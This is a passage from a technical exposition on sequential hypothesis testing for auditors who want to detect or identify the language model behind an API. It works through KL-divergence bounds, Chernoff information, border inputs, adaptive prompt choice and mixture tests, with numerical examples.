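
In the extreme case, the behavior never occurs under P0. One occurrence then proves P1, so D(P1‖P0) is infinite and the lower bound on E₁[N] is zero. This bound is useless because the auditor still has to wait for the behavior to appear. If the behavior occurs in 10% of replies under P1, a test that stops at the first occurrence, or after 29 replies without one, has a miss rate of 4.7%. It takes 9.5 queries on average under P1. Under P0 it always takes 29 queries, close to the lower bound of 28.4 for a 5% miss rate and no false alarms.

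### Tests that can only accept P1

A one-sided test, which never accepts P0, stops with probability one when P1 is true and with probability at most α when P0 is true. The verdict is now simply whether the test stops, and kl(1, α) is ln(1/α), so the bound becomes

E₁[N] ≥ ln(1/α) / D(P1‖P0).

Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove the bound for any null hypothesis, including composite ones. The divergence in the bound is then the smallest divergence to any distribution that the null allows. They also state that the bound is tight for two simple hypotheses as α tends to zero. In that limit, the expected length of Wald's one-sided test divided by ln(1/α) tends to 1/D(P1‖P0), and no test has a smaller limit.

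Tightness in this sense concerns only a ratio in the limit, so a tight test can still take many more queries than the bound at any particular α. A test that ignored its first 100 replies and then ran normally would also qualify, because 100 queries are negligible beside ln(1/α) once α is small enough. In Example B at α = 5%, that test would take about 249 queries instead of 149. Agrawal and colleagues say they do not examine finer notions of optimality, which would distinguish the two tests.

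Example A shows how quickly the ratio improves. The one-sided test stops when the lead reaches the smallest k for which 9ᵏ is at least 1/α, and each reply adds 0.8 to the lead on average.

| False-alarm target | Required lead | Average queries | KL bound | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 3.75 | 2.62 | 43% |
| One in a million | 7 | 8.75 | 7.86 | 11% |
| One in a trillion | 13 | 16.25 | 15.72 | 3% |

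The excess is always less than 1.25 queries. It looks large at 1% only because the whole test is so short.

For independent replies, Agrawal and colleagues prove that the limit applies to individual runs as well as to the average. With probability one, the length of a run divided by ln(1/α) cannot stay below 1/D(P1‖P0) as α shrinks through the powers of 1/e. So if a test's average length approaches the bound, most of its runs must differ from that average by only a small fraction of it. This conclusion requires some assumption about how evidence arrives. *Optimal sequential tests yield log-optimal e-processes* (2026) constructs an artificial case in which all the information is available at the start. The expected length is optimal in the limit, but every run takes either half or one and a half times the expected length, with equal probability.

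Even with independent replies, the spread of run lengths relative to their average shrinks slowly as α falls. In Example B, the standard deviation of the one-sided test's length is about 81% of its average at α = 5%, and still about 38% at α = one in a million. At the error rates auditors use, meeting the KL bound therefore gives little protection against a long run.

### Fixed budgets and Chernoff information

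An auditor who commits to n queries in advance must also obey the KL bound, but usually cannot get near it under both hypotheses. If the two errors matter equally, a different quantity governs the fixed budget. The Chernoff information of P1 and P0 is

C = max over s between 0 and 1 of −ln Σ P1(x)ˢ P0(x)¹⁻ˢ.

*The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024) gives the standard result that the error of the best test falls as e^(−nC), up to a correction in the exponent that becomes negligible relative to n.

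One half of this result has a short proof. The best test accepts whichever hypothesis makes the history more probable, so its two error rates add up to the sum, over all histories, of the smaller of the two probabilities. The smaller of two probabilities a and b is at most aˢb¹⁻ˢ for any s between 0 and 1. Summing this bound over all histories of n independent replies, with the best choice of s, shows that the two error rates add up to at most e^(−nC).

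For small error rates ε, the fixed plan therefore needs about ln(1/ε)/C queries and the sequential test about ln(1/ε)/D. In Example B, C is 0.0051 nats, a quarter of either KL divergence, so the saving approaches 75% as ε shrinks.

The factor of four arises because a fixed plan must send enough queries on every run to guard against the unlucky ones. When the hypotheses are close, the total after n replies is roughly normal, with mean nD and variance 2nD if P1 is true. A fixed plan errs when the total ends below zero, which happens with probability of about e^(−nD/4). To reduce this to ε, the auditor must send enough queries to bring the average total, nD, to 4 ln(1/ε). A sequential test stops as soon as the total reaches ln(1/ε), and sends more queries only on the runs that need them.

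At ordinary error rates the saving is smaller because e^(−nD/4) overstates the risk of a fixed plan. For a 5% error rate, the average total must lie 1.645 standard deviations above zero. The exponential estimate of the error rate at that distance is 26%, five times the true figure. In Example B, an auditor who used the Chernoff rate as an exact error rate would plan about 590 queries, when 268 are enough. The effect of this overstatement shrinks slowly as ε decreases, as the next table shows for close hypotheses.

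| Both error rates | Average evidence at the end, sequential test (nats) | Average evidence at the end, fixed plan (nats) | Saving in queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.65 | 5.41 | 51% |
| 1% | 4.50 | 10.82 | 58% |
| 0.1% | 6.89 | 19.10 | 64% |
| One in a million | 13.82 | 45.19 | 69% |
| One in a trillion | 27.63 | 98.97 | 72% |

The sequential column gives kl(1 − ε, ε). The fixed column gives 2z², where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability ε. The first row shows the saving of about half that Doerks and colleagues calculated for Brownian motion.

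The saving tends to three quarters only when the hypotheses are close together. In Example A, C is −ln 0.6 = 0.511 nats and the KL divergence is 1.758, so the saving tends to 71%. For "yes" rates of 0.99 and 0.01, it tends to 64%. When single replies are very informative, a fixed plan needs proportionally fewer extra queries to allow for misleading replies.

Unequal error targets also change the savings. In Example B with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and a miss rate of 5%, the fixed plan needs about 553 queries. The sequential test averages about 316 if P1 is true and 146 if P0 is true, saving 43% and 74%. If the auditor lowers the false-alarm target to one in a trillion, the savings become about 31% and 92%. *Signal Recovery With Multistage Tests And Without Sparsity Constraints* (2022) describes the general pattern, in which a fixed-size test can come close to the sequential optimum under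 one hypothesis, but only with a severe loss under the other.

When error rates are small, auditors don't have to recalculate after every reply. They could send slightly more than ln(1/ε)/D queries, stop if the total is beyond a threshold, and otherwise continue to the full fixed budget. As ε shrinks, the second batch becomes too rare to affect the average much. *Reliability of Sequential Hypothesis Testing Can Be Achieved by an Almost-Fixed-Length Test* (2016) shows that tests of nearly fixed length can match fully sequential tests on error exponents, the rates at which both errors fall as the average length grows. At a 5% error rate, the second batch would be common, so checking more often is worthwhile.

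### Measuring the gap

A test that takes longer than the KL bound might be inefficient, or it might be making fewer errors than the auditor asked for. Akshay Balsubramani's *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, from October 2026, separates the two by turning each inequality in the proof into an equation with an explicit remainder. For a test of two simple hypotheses, the average evidence at the end is the sum of three terms:

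- kl(1 − β, α) at the target error rates;
- the increase in kl that results from the test's actual error rates, which Balsubramani calls the "uniform" term;
- the divergence that remains in the history once the verdict is known, called the "process" term.

In Example A with 1% targets, the average total is 6.57 nats, of which the targets account for 4.50 and the uniform term for 2.07. The process term is zero, so the whole excess over the bound comes from the lower error rates.

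The process term can be computed from the final totals. For each verdict, it compares the average of S_N with −ln of the average of e^(−S_N). The term is zero if all runs with the same verdict end at the same total, however large the overshoot, and otherwise it grows with the spread of the overshoot.

Balsubramani applied this calculation to purchase and visit rates from the Hillstrom marketing experiment. Among customers who received an e-mail about men's merchandise, 1.25% made a purchase and 18.28% visited the site, compared with 0.57% and 10.62% in a control group that received no e-mail. For each outcome, Wald's test took one customer at a time and tested the higher rate against the lower one, with equal error targets from 10% down to 0.01%. At 5% targets, the KL bound is about 870 customers for purchases and about 100 for visits, because the divergence per customer is more than eight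 times as large for visits.

The uniform term made up most of the excess, because the actual false-alarm rates were only 77% to 82% of their targets, while the miss rates were 96% to 102% of theirs. The false-alarm rates were further below target because a purchase raises the total by about 0.79 nats and can carry it well past the upper threshold. A customer who buys nothing lowers the total by about 0.007 nats, so it barely passes the lower threshold. When the lower rate was true and most runs ended at the lower threshold, the average length was within 0.07% of the bound at the test's actual error rates.

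The process term was between 0.009 and 0.018 nats when the higher rate was true. For purchases, 0.018 nats correspond to about six customers, so no other test with the same error rates could save more than about six out of several hundred. An auditor who finds Wald's test too slow can therefore save more queries by finding a more informative prompt or accepting higher error rates than by changing the stopping rule. The calculation took only the rates from the experiment and assumed independent customers with constant rates, so it checks the overshoot but not whether real observations fit the model.

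Balsubramani also examined a test for any difference between the two groups' rates. It was set using the true effect size, which favors the test, but it still needed 18% to 62% more pairs of customers than its limiting bound. One identifiable part of the excess was ln 2, or 0.69 nats, because the test allowed for a difference in either direction and so reserved half its false-alarm allowance for a direction that almost never occurred. With a 5% allowance, that is a substantial addition to ln 20, or 3.00 nats, but with an allowance of one in a million it is only 5% of the total.

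## How much one reply reveals and how to choose the query

"Information gain per observation" can mean either KL divergence or mutual information. KL divergence determines the average length of a sequential test, so an auditor who divides by mutual information instead gets the wrong query budget. A later section examines a published bound on attack queries whose proof conflates the two.

### Two measures of information

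Suppose that both hypotheses are equally likely at the start. Let Q be their mixture, which gives each reply the average of its probabilities under P1 and P0. The mutual information between the hypothesis and one reply is

I = ½ D(P1‖Q) + ½ D(P0‖Q).

The mutual information between the hypothesis and the reply is also called the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Naghshvar, Javidi and Wigger (2013), in *Extrinsic Jensen–Shannon Divergence*, write it as the uncertainty (entropy) about the reply minus the uncertainty that remains once the hypothesis is known.

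It follows from this formula that mutual information cannot exceed one bit. P1 and P0 each make up half of Q, so no reply can be more than twice as probable under either of them as under Q. D(P1‖P0) has no upper limit, because the ratio of P1 to P0 is not bounded in this way.

| Bits per reply | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence when P1 is true | 2.536 | 0.0290 |
| Chernoff information | 0.737 | 0.0073 |
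| Mutual information, hypotheses equally likely | 0.531 | 0.0073 |

In Example B the KL divergence is about four times the mutual information. This ratio holds for any two hypotheses that are close together, because KL divergence then grows with the square of the distance between the distributions. The mixture lies halfway between the two hypotheses, so the divergence of each from the mixture is a quarter of its divergence from the other.

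The two measures also accumulate differently. In Example A, two replies have a KL divergence of 5.072 bits, exactly double that of one reply, but their mutual information is only 0.742 bits. *Unsupervised Active Learning in Large Domains* (2013) makes the general point that a measure with an upper limit cannot keep adding up over many observations. Once one answer leads by three replies, the auditor is almost certain of the verdict, so the next reply has a mutual information of about 0.0035 bits, although its KL divergence is still 2.536 bits.

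Mutual information and KL divergence each give a valid lower bound on the number of queries if the auditor pairs them with the right measure of uncertainty. In *Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, Naghshvar and Javidi (2013) explain both bounds by noting that the number of observations must be at least the total reduction in uncertainty divided by the largest average reduction from one observation. That largest reduction is a mutual information if uncertainty means entropy, and a KL divergence if it means the log-likelihood ratio.

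In Example A with 5% error rates, the auditor starts with one bit of entropy and may end with 0.286 bits. Removing the other 0.714 bits at 0.531 bits per reply takes at least 1.3 queries, close to the KL bound of 1.5. With error rates of one in a million, the KL bound rises to 7.9 queries, but the entropy bound rises only to 1.9 because the auditor has just one bit to remove.

The test that stops at a lead of seven replies meets an error target of one in a million with an average of 8.75 queries. Dividing the logarithm of the inverse error rate by the mutual information wrongly gives a minimum of about 38 queries (19.9/0.531).

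### What the auditor can read

An auditor who receives log probabilities along with the text can discard them, then reduce the text to a yes-or-no label for whether the reply was a refusal. By the data-processing inequality, neither step can increase the divergence. Log probabilities with text therefore reveal at least as much as text alone, and text reveals at least as much as the label.

How much information a label loses depends on how it groups the answers. Suppose a prompt asks for a color. Under P1 the model answers red or green 40% of the time each, and blue or yellow 10% each. Under P0 these rates are swapped. The KL divergence of the full answer is 0.6 ln 4, or 0.832 nats. A label that records only whether the answer is "red or green" keeps all of it, because every answer with the same label has the same likelihood ratio. A label that records only whether the answer is "red or blue"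 provides no information, however many replies the auditor collects, because "red or blue" has probability 50% under both hypotheses.

Kulynych and Asoodeh (2026), in *Integral Probability Boundaries*, calculate how much any label's frequency could differ between two models. They plot the detection rate of the likelihood-ratio test on the full reply against its false-alarm rate. No test can achieve a higher detection rate at the same false-alarm rate, so if a label applies to a given share of one model's replies, the curve gives the largest share of the other model's replies to which it could apply. Reversing the models' roles gives the smallest share.

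They estimated these limits for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model, using 512-token replies to harmful requests. The baseline ran on the Transformers software library, and the versions compared with it ran on vLLM, a program for serving models to many users. On StrongREJECT, one of their three sets of requests, moving the uncompressed model to vLLM could change the compliance rate by at most about five percentage points. The limits were much wider for two versions with compressed weights.

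If a label's rate can differ by at most five percentage points between P0 and P1, a test based on that label can take many queries. With a rate of 10% under P0 and 15% under P1, a sequential test with 5% error rates would need at least 217 queries on average when P1 is true. An auditor who sees only such labels might need hundreds of replies, even where the full text would distinguish P0 from P1 sooner.

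To use the full text of a reply, the auditor must calculate its probability under both hypotheses, which usually means running both models. If the auditor uses only a label, they can instead sample each candidate model beforehand and count how often each label appears.

### Adding up the tokens

Each token's probability depends on the tokens before it, and the log-likelihood ratio of a whole reply is the sum of the log-likelihood ratios of its tokens. Averaging under P1 gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

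D(P1‖P0) = Σₜ E₁[divergence of token t, given the tokens before it].

The average is over beginnings of replies drawn from P1. Tokens within a reply can depend on each other, as long as separate replies are independent. If two models differ by an average of 0.01 nats per token, a 200-token reply has a divergence of 2 nats, more than a reply in Example A.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use a related calculation to argue that the advantage of expensive models over cheap ones will shrink. They ask how many tokens of human text an ideal observer needs to decide which of two models predicts the text better. Each token adds its log-likelihood ratio, with model A in place of P1 and model B in place of P0. The average of this term is the difference in loss, where a model's loss is the average of −ln of the probability it gives to the next token. With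 5% error rates, the formula is

expected tokens = 2.65 / difference in loss.

Under the scaling law they use, a model trained with 10²⁵ arithmetic operations has a loss 0.061 nats lower than one trained with 10²⁴. By the formula, it takes about 43 tokens to tell which model is better. For models trained with 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations, the difference is 0.030 nats, and the number of tokens rises to 88.

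The difference in loss is D(text‖B) − D(text‖A), where "text" is the distribution of human writing. It can be zero for two models that behave quite differently, so an auditor who wants to know which model wrote a reply should not use it. Suppose a certain word follows half the time in human text, while model A gives it a probability of 0.6 and model B gives it 0.4. The models have equal loss on human text, but kl(0.6, 0.4) is 0.081 nats, so an auditor could tell them apart after about 33 such tokens of model output.

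The 5% error rate is also doubtful. Wald's thresholds control the errors when the observations come from one of the two hypotheses, but here they come from human writers. If the true rate is 0.57 and the models give 0.6 and 0.5, the formula predicts about 332 tokens. Approximating the running total as Brownian motion instead gives an average of about 194 tokens and a 24% chance of choosing the worse model. Gundlach and colleagues note a different weakness, that words in natural language can depend on words arbitrarily far away, which breaks the formula's assumptions about the text.

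### Border inputs

The choice of prompt can change the divergence far more than the length of the reply can. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens are tied, or nearly tied, as the most likely first token of the reply. At such a prompt, even a tiny change in the model's weights would visibly alter the first token.

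Border inputs work because of temperature, a setting that many APIs let the user choose. A model computes a score for every token, divides the scores by the temperature T, and converts the results into probabilities. For two leading tokens with scores z₁ and z₂, the log odds between them are (z₁ − z₂)/T. If a change to the model moves the difference between the scores by a small amount Δ, the log odds move by Δ/T, and the KL divergence of the first token is approximately

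D ≈ ½ p(1 − p) (Δ/T)²,

where p is the probability of the leading token. Lowering the temperature increases the last factor. If one token is clearly ahead, however, it also drives p towards 1, and p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than 1/T² grows. At an exact tie, p stays at one half whatever the temperature.

The next table shows the effect of a 0.01 change in the difference between the scores. The query counts are the KL bound at 5% error rates when the model has changed.

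| Temperature | Divergence at a tie (nats) | Queries at a tie | Queries if one token leads by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000125 | 212,000 | about 270,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.00125 | 2,120 | over 10 million |
| 0.01 | 0.111 | 24 | impossible in practice |

Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version for small changes to the weights. As the temperature approaches zero, their signal-to-noise ratio falls to zero if a single token has the highest score, but grows without limit for almost every direction of weight change if two or more tokens tie for the highest score.

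At a temperature near zero, an unchanged model picks each of two tied tokens half the time, and a changed model always picks the same one. Each reply with that token is then only twice as probable if the model has changed, so the divergence in that case is at most ln 2, or 0.693 nats. At 5% error rates, a verdict therefore still needs at least about four queries.

In theory, scores are real numbers and exact ties have probability zero. Chauvin and colleagues nevertheless found many, which they attribute to limited numerical precision and to small variations between runs on the same server. To find border inputs, their method sends many short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one reply. This requires no access to the weights or log probabilities. Of 131 commercial endpoints, which served 78 models from 34 providers, 78% had at least one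 border input among 2,000 prompts. (Asking for a random string is another way to get replies with many plausible first tokens.)

For monitoring, the test sends each of five border inputs three times. A single prompt would be unreliable, since an unchanged model with a two-way tie has a 25% chance of giving the same token three times. If the prompts are independent, the chance of this on all five is about 0.1%. The test statistic is the average distance between the new replies and 50 reference replies per prompt.

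They tested the method on nine open models with between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters, which they changed in controlled ways such as fine-tuning, pruning and adding random noise. They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a changed model scores higher than an unchanged one. At OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1, checking one endpoint every hour would cost $2.20 a year and achieve 0.90. Model Equality Testing, the best rival that also uses only text, achieved 0.61 at that price and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88, hence their claim of a thirtyfold saving. With border inputs, the area was still 0.87 when the change was a single step of fine-tuning.

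Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and identified eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the provider had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model.

High sensitivity is useful for detecting any change, but less useful for accusing a provider. The reply to a border input can also change because of new hardware or a software update, and it doesn't show what changed. Border inputs are also specific to a model. A border input for one model was hardly more likely than any other prompt to be a border input for a different model.

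### Choosing the next prompt from earlier replies

An auditor with several prompts can use the replies so far to choose the next prompt. Herman Chernoff developed the theory for this in *Sequential Design of Experiments* (1959). His rule is to find the hypothesis that currently looks most likely, then choose the experiment that would best separate it from the alternatives if it were true. With two hypotheses, the auditor picks the prompt with the largest D(P1‖P0) when P1 looks more likely, and the one with the largest D(P0‖P1) when P0 does.

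Suppose prompt X elicits some behavior in 10% of replies under P1 and 1% under P0, the same rates as in the previous section. Prompt Y elicits another behavior in 1% of replies under P1 and 10% under P0.

| KL divergence per reply (nats) | Prompt X | Prompt Y |
|---|---|---|
| When P1 is true | 0.1445 | 0.0713 |
| When P0 is true | 0.0713 | 0.1445 |

The query counts here assume error rates of one in a million and ignore overshoot and the early replies. An auditor who always sends prompt X needs about 96 queries if P1 is true and 194 if P0 is true. Alternating between the prompts takes about 128 in either case. Chernoff's rule soon settles on the better prompt for the true hypothesis and takes about 96 in either case.

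*Sequentiality and Adaptivity Gains in Active Hypothesis Testing* (Naghshvar and Javidi, 2012) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for the saving from adaptive choice between two hypotheses to grow with the logarithm of the required accuracy. If one prompt is the most informative under both hypotheses, an adaptive rule has no such advantage in the limit of small error rates.

A popular alternative is to choose the prompt whose next reply has the greatest mutual information with the hypothesis, given the auditor's current beliefs. This greedy rule favors prompts on which the plausible candidates disagree. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2025) uses it to choose which queries people should annotate to find the best of several language models. If two models that could each be the best respond similarly to a query, annotating it is unlikely to show which is better.

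Greedy information gain can still choose the wrong prompt every time. Suppose P1 has posterior probability b, close to 1. The mixture Q is then almost identical to P1, and the mutual information of the next reply is approximately (1 − b) × D(P0‖P1). The rule therefore favors the prompt that would provide the most evidence if P1 were false, but the auditor needs a large D(P1‖P0) to finish the test quickly when P1 is true. In the example above, the greedy rule chooses Y whenever P1 leads and X whenever P0 leads. It takes about 194 queries under either hypothesis, twice as many as Chernoff's rule.

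Chernoff (1973), in *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments*, likewise notes that maximizing the expected reduction in entropy is not optimal in the limit except in special symmetric problems. He puts this down to looking only one step ahead. But a different score can repair the rule in this example without looking any further ahead. Naghshvar and colleagues propose comparing each hypothesis with the mixture of its rivals, leaving the hypothesis itself out. For two hypotheses this gives

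b D(P1‖P0) + (1 − b) D(P0‖P1).

As b approaches 1, the score approaches the divergence in the order the auditor needs, so an auditor who maximizes it chooses X when the evidence favors P1. The score can also exceed one bit. Naghshvar and colleagues proved that greedily maximizing it gives the best possible error exponent for sending messages over a noisy channel with feedback, a problem closely related to testing among many hypotheses.

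Asymptotic results can mislead at the error rates that auditors use. Chernoff's survey describes simulations by Meeter, Pirie and Blot in which a rule based on an approximation to entropy reduction needed fewer observations than Chernoff's rule at error rates of about 5%. One task was to find the odd coin in a group, and the other was to match three known averages to three populations. Chernoff's rule gives a guess based on a few observations the same weight as one based on many, so it can waste early observations on uninformative experiments.

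Naghshvar and Javidi's policy postpones the commitment by first using a mix of experiments that can distinguish every pair of hypotheses. It switches to Chernoff's rule only when the probability of one hypothesis passes a set threshold above one half. *Active Hypothesis Testing* (2019) describes the same division into exploration and verification, and notes that exploration takes a negligible share of the queries in the limit. At 5% error rates, exploration may take most of the queries.

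When there are more than two candidates, the test must rule out every rival to the leading one, so its length depends on the rival that is hardest to rule out. Suppose model A leads. One prompt gives 1 nat of evidence per reply against model B but none against model C, and another gives 0.5 nats against C but none against B. The auditor should send the second prompt twice as often as the first, so that evidence against both rivals grows at a third of a nat per query.

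All of these rules assume that the auditor knows how each candidate would reply. If the auditor tests with a mistaken distribution P̂1 in place of P1, the average evidence per reply when P1 is true falls from D(P1‖P0) to D(P1‖P0) − D(P1‖P̂1). In Example B, an auditor who believes the "yes" rate under P1 is 0.65 instead of 0.6 loses 27% of this evidence. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) finds a similar penalty when a tester uses past data to predict which questions a model will answer correctly. One of its two methods slows down by a term like a KL divergence between predicted and true correctness. Concentrating queries on a few questions also slows the estimates, so the tester has to balance choosing promising questions against spreading queries more widely.

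### Identifying one of many models

Choosing among many candidates takes both measures of information. Naghshvar and colleagues give a formula by the information theorist Burnashev for the average number of uses of a noisy channel needed to send one of M messages:

log M / C + log(1/ε) / C₁,

where ε is the error rate, C is the largest mutual information that one use can provide and C₁ is the largest KL divergence. Roughly, the first term is the cost of finding a good candidate and the second is the cost of confirming it. Applied to an audit, the formula would require a prompt for every way of dividing the candidates into two groups. Suppose models in one group say "yes" 90% of the time and the others 10%, as in Example A. Identifying one of 1,024 models with an error rate of one in a million would then take about 19 queries to find the candidate and 8 to confirm it.

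Real prompts do not divide models so conveniently, and preparing a good set of them costs money. In *Identifying Intelligent Processes via Online Sequential Testing* (Das and Gupta, 2026), an evaluator first decides which groups of probes to build, paying for each group once, and then uses those probes to identify an unknown model from a known list of M models.

To compare models, the evaluator sorts replies into a few categories, such as success and various kinds of failure. The separation between two models on a probe, which ranges from 0 to 2, is the sum of the absolute differences between their category probabilities. Das and Gupta require every pair of models to have a separation of at least η on at least one probe.

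Finding the cheapest set of probes that meets this condition is a weighted set cover problem, where each group of probes covers the pairs of models it separates and every pair must be covered. Four models, A to D, form six pairs. Probes that separate A and B from C and D cover four of them, and probes that separate A and C from B and D cover the remaining two, so the evaluator needs only two groups.

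With such a set, Das and Gupta prove that an error rate of δ never requires more than

(M − 1) × ⌈(8/η²) ln((M − 1)/δ)⌉

queries, where the brackets mean rounding up. The proof runs a knockout tournament.

1. For any two models with separation η, some group of categories has probabilities that differ by at least η/2. The evaluator sends that pair's probe n times and counts how often the reply falls in this group.
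2. The evaluator keeps whichever model predicts a frequency on the same side of the midpoint as the observed one. If one of the two is the true model, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, limits the chance of eliminating it to e^(−nη²/8).
3. The winner meets the next candidate, so there are M − 1 comparisons in total. The true model survives if it wins every comparison it takes part in, and there are at most M − 1 of these. Choosing n so that each fails with probability at most δ/(M − 1) keeps the total error at or below δ.

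For ten models, a separation η of 0.5 and a 5% error rate, 8/η² is 32 and ln(9/0.05) is 5.193. Their product is 166.2, so each comparison takes 167 queries, and nine comparisons take 1,503 in total.

Most of that number comes from the method of proof. Suppose that for every pair the two probabilities are 0.625 and 0.375, which is about the hardest case with a difference of 0.25. An SPRT for each comparison ends when one answer leads by 11 replies, which takes about 44 queries on average if one of the two models is the true one. If neither is, the replies may favor neither answer, and the average can reach 121. The whole tournament would then average about 390 queries if the true model is in the first comparison, and at most about 1,010 if it enters last.

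Das and Gupta say that their margin gives only an upper limit. The true minimum also depends on the prior probabilities, the full distributions of the replies, the KL divergences in both directions and the gains from adaptive choice. They mention greedy information gain as a possible way to choose probes but do not claim it is optimal.

Preparing the probes can take far more queries than using them. The evaluator must estimate how every candidate replies to every potential probe, and Das and Gupta give a sample size that guarantees good estimates for all of them at once. Suppose there are ten models, 20 potential probes and four reply categories, and the evaluator wants every selected pair to have a separation of at least 0.5, wants to miss no pair with a separation of 0.7 or more, and accepts a 5% chance that the calibration fails. The formula requires 5,306 samples for each model on each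 probe, or about 1.06 million in total. This is a worst-case guarantee, and a less cautious evaluator could use fewer. The calibration is also easier to justify if the evaluator will test many endpoints against the same list. However, the procedure always returns a model from that list, even when the endpoint serves something else.

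## Testing when the alternative is not known in advance

Wald's test needs a specific P1, which auditors seldom know. They have to guess one or use a test that does without it.

### What a wrong guess costs

A mistaken P1 reduces the evidence per reply, as the previous section showed. If the replies come from a distribution Q, the running total grows on average by

D(Q‖P0) − D(Q‖P1)

per query, because ln(P1/P0) equals ln(Q/P0) − ln(Q/P1). Fellouris and Tartakovsky (2011), in *Nearly Minimax One-Sided Mixture-Based Sequential Tests*, show that the average length of a one-sided test is the threshold plus the average overshoot, divided by this difference, as long as the difference is positive.

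In the next table, "yes" has probability 0.5 under P0, but its true probability is 0.6. The auditor runs a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Guessed "yes" rate | Growth per query (nats) | Average queries, ignoring overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.0072 | 416 |
| 0.55 | 0.0150 | 199 |
| 0.60 (correct) | 0.0201 | 149 |
| 0.65 | 0.0147 | 203 |
| 0.70 | −0.0024 | no finite average |
| 0.80 | −0.0845 | no finite average |

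A guess of 0.7 fails even though the true rate, 0.6, is halfway between 0.5 and 0.7. The divergence kl(0.6, 0.7) is 0.0226 nats and kl(0.6, 0.5) is 0.0201, so on average the evidence slightly favors P0. With a guess of 0.8, the one-sided test stops on at most 32% of runs, and a two-sided test with 5% thresholds would clear this provider about three times in four.

For yes-or-no replies, it is safer to set P1 at the smallest difference that matters, because guessing too large a difference can reverse the verdict, while guessing too small only slows the test down. For example, if the true rate is 0.8 and the auditor guesses 0.6, the test takes about 30 queries instead of the 16 it would take with a correct guess.

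None of these guesses raises the false-alarm rate, because that depends only on P0. An error in P0 is more dangerous because it can raise that rate. Suppose an honest provider really says "yes" 51% of the time, and the auditor tests 0.5 against 0.6. The upper limit on the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to about 9%. If the honest rate is 56%, the total drifts upwards, and a one-sided test will eventually flag every honest provider, however small α is. Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas (2021), in *Mismatched Binary Hypothesis Testing*, found that tests using wrong distributions for both hypotheses are more sensitive to errors in those distributions than to an adversary who tampers with the observations.

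### Letting the replies choose the alternative

A natural fix is to use the alternative that best fits the replies. If a fraction p̂ of n replies are "yes", that alternative is p̂. The resulting ratio is called the generalized likelihood ratio, and its logarithm is n × kl(p̂, 0.5). With 60 "yes" replies out of 100, the logarithm is 2.01 nats, the same as if the auditor had chosen 0.6 as the alternative from the start.

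The generalized likelihood ratio is inflated because the auditor picks the alternative after seeing the replies used to test it. After one reply, p̂ is either 0 or 1, so the ratio is 2 whatever the reply was. Under P0, an ordinary likelihood ratio averages 1, but the generalized ratio averages 2 after one reply, 2.5 after two and about 13 after 100. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) raises the same objection to p-values, which correspond to the best bet in hindsight, and calls this "double dipping". If P0 is true and the auditor keeps querying until the generalized ratio reaches 20, the test will eventually raise a false alarm with probability 1.

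One remedy is to raise the threshold as replies accumulate. *Nonparametric iterated-logarithm extensions of the sequential generalized likelihood ratio test* (2020) studies tests that stop when the logarithm of the ratio crosses a rising threshold, which can rise very slowly. *Mixture Martingales Revisited with Applications to Sequential Tests and Confidence Intervals* (2018) describes thresholds for a centered sum of n observations that grow like √(2n ln ln n), only slightly faster than the sum's typical fluctuations.

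Another remedy is to estimate the alternative for each reply from the earlier replies alone. For example, after k "yes" replies out of n, the auditor can set the alternative probability of a "yes" on the next reply to (k + 1)/(n + 2). Because the auditor fixes this alternative before seeing the reply, the next factor in the likelihood ratio averages one under P0, and the threshold 1/α remains valid.

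A mixture achieves the same by averaging likelihood ratios over many alternatives, with weights that the auditor fixes beforehand. Each ratio averages one under P0, so their weighted average does too. For yes-or-no replies with P0 at 0.5, the running estimate above and a uniform mixture over all rates from 0 to 1 give exactly the same score,

2ⁿ / [(n + 1) × (n choose k)].

After 60 "yes" replies out of 100, the uniform mixture gives a score of only 0.91, while the correct alternative would give 7.5. The mixture's score is lower because it puts much of its weight on rates far from the true one. If the replies continue in that proportion, its score reaches 20 after about 278 queries, compared with about 149 for the correct alternative.

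Auditors who can list a few plausible alternatives need fewer queries. Suppose they put equal weights on 0.55, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The mixture is always at least a quarter of its largest component, so it reaches 20 no later than any single component reaches 80. The test therefore requires at most ln 4, or 1.39 nats, of extra evidence. If the true rate is 0.6, it takes no more than about 218 queries on average. If the true rate is 0.8, it takes no more than about 23, which is fewer than the 30 queries of a test that uses 0.6 alone.

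With a continuous range of alternatives, any test must gather some extra evidence. Fellouris and Tartakovsky cite a result by Moshe Pollak that, for a range excluding values near the null, the worst-case average evidence at the end of any test is at least ln(1/α) + ½ ln ln(1/α), up to a bounded term. The ½ ln ln(1/α) term is 0.5 nats at α = 5% and 1.3 nats at one in a million, so the bounded term may matter more at practical error rates. Fellouris and Tartakovsky measure the worst case in nats because a test that minimizes the largest average number of queries focuses on the hardest alternative and uses more queries than necessary on the easier ones.

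If replies carry graded scores instead of "yes" or "no", the auditor can use a normal mixture. Bibaut and colleagues study the statistic

½ [S²/(n + λ) − ln((n + λ)/λ)],

where S is the sum of n scores, scaled to have mean zero under the null and a variance of about one. The constant λ sets which sizes of difference the mixture favors. The auditor collects an initial batch of replies before checking the statistic for the first time. Bibaut and colleagues prove that the false-alarm rate approaches its target as this batch grows, even if the scores are dependent and not normally distributed.

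### Bets against the null hypothesis

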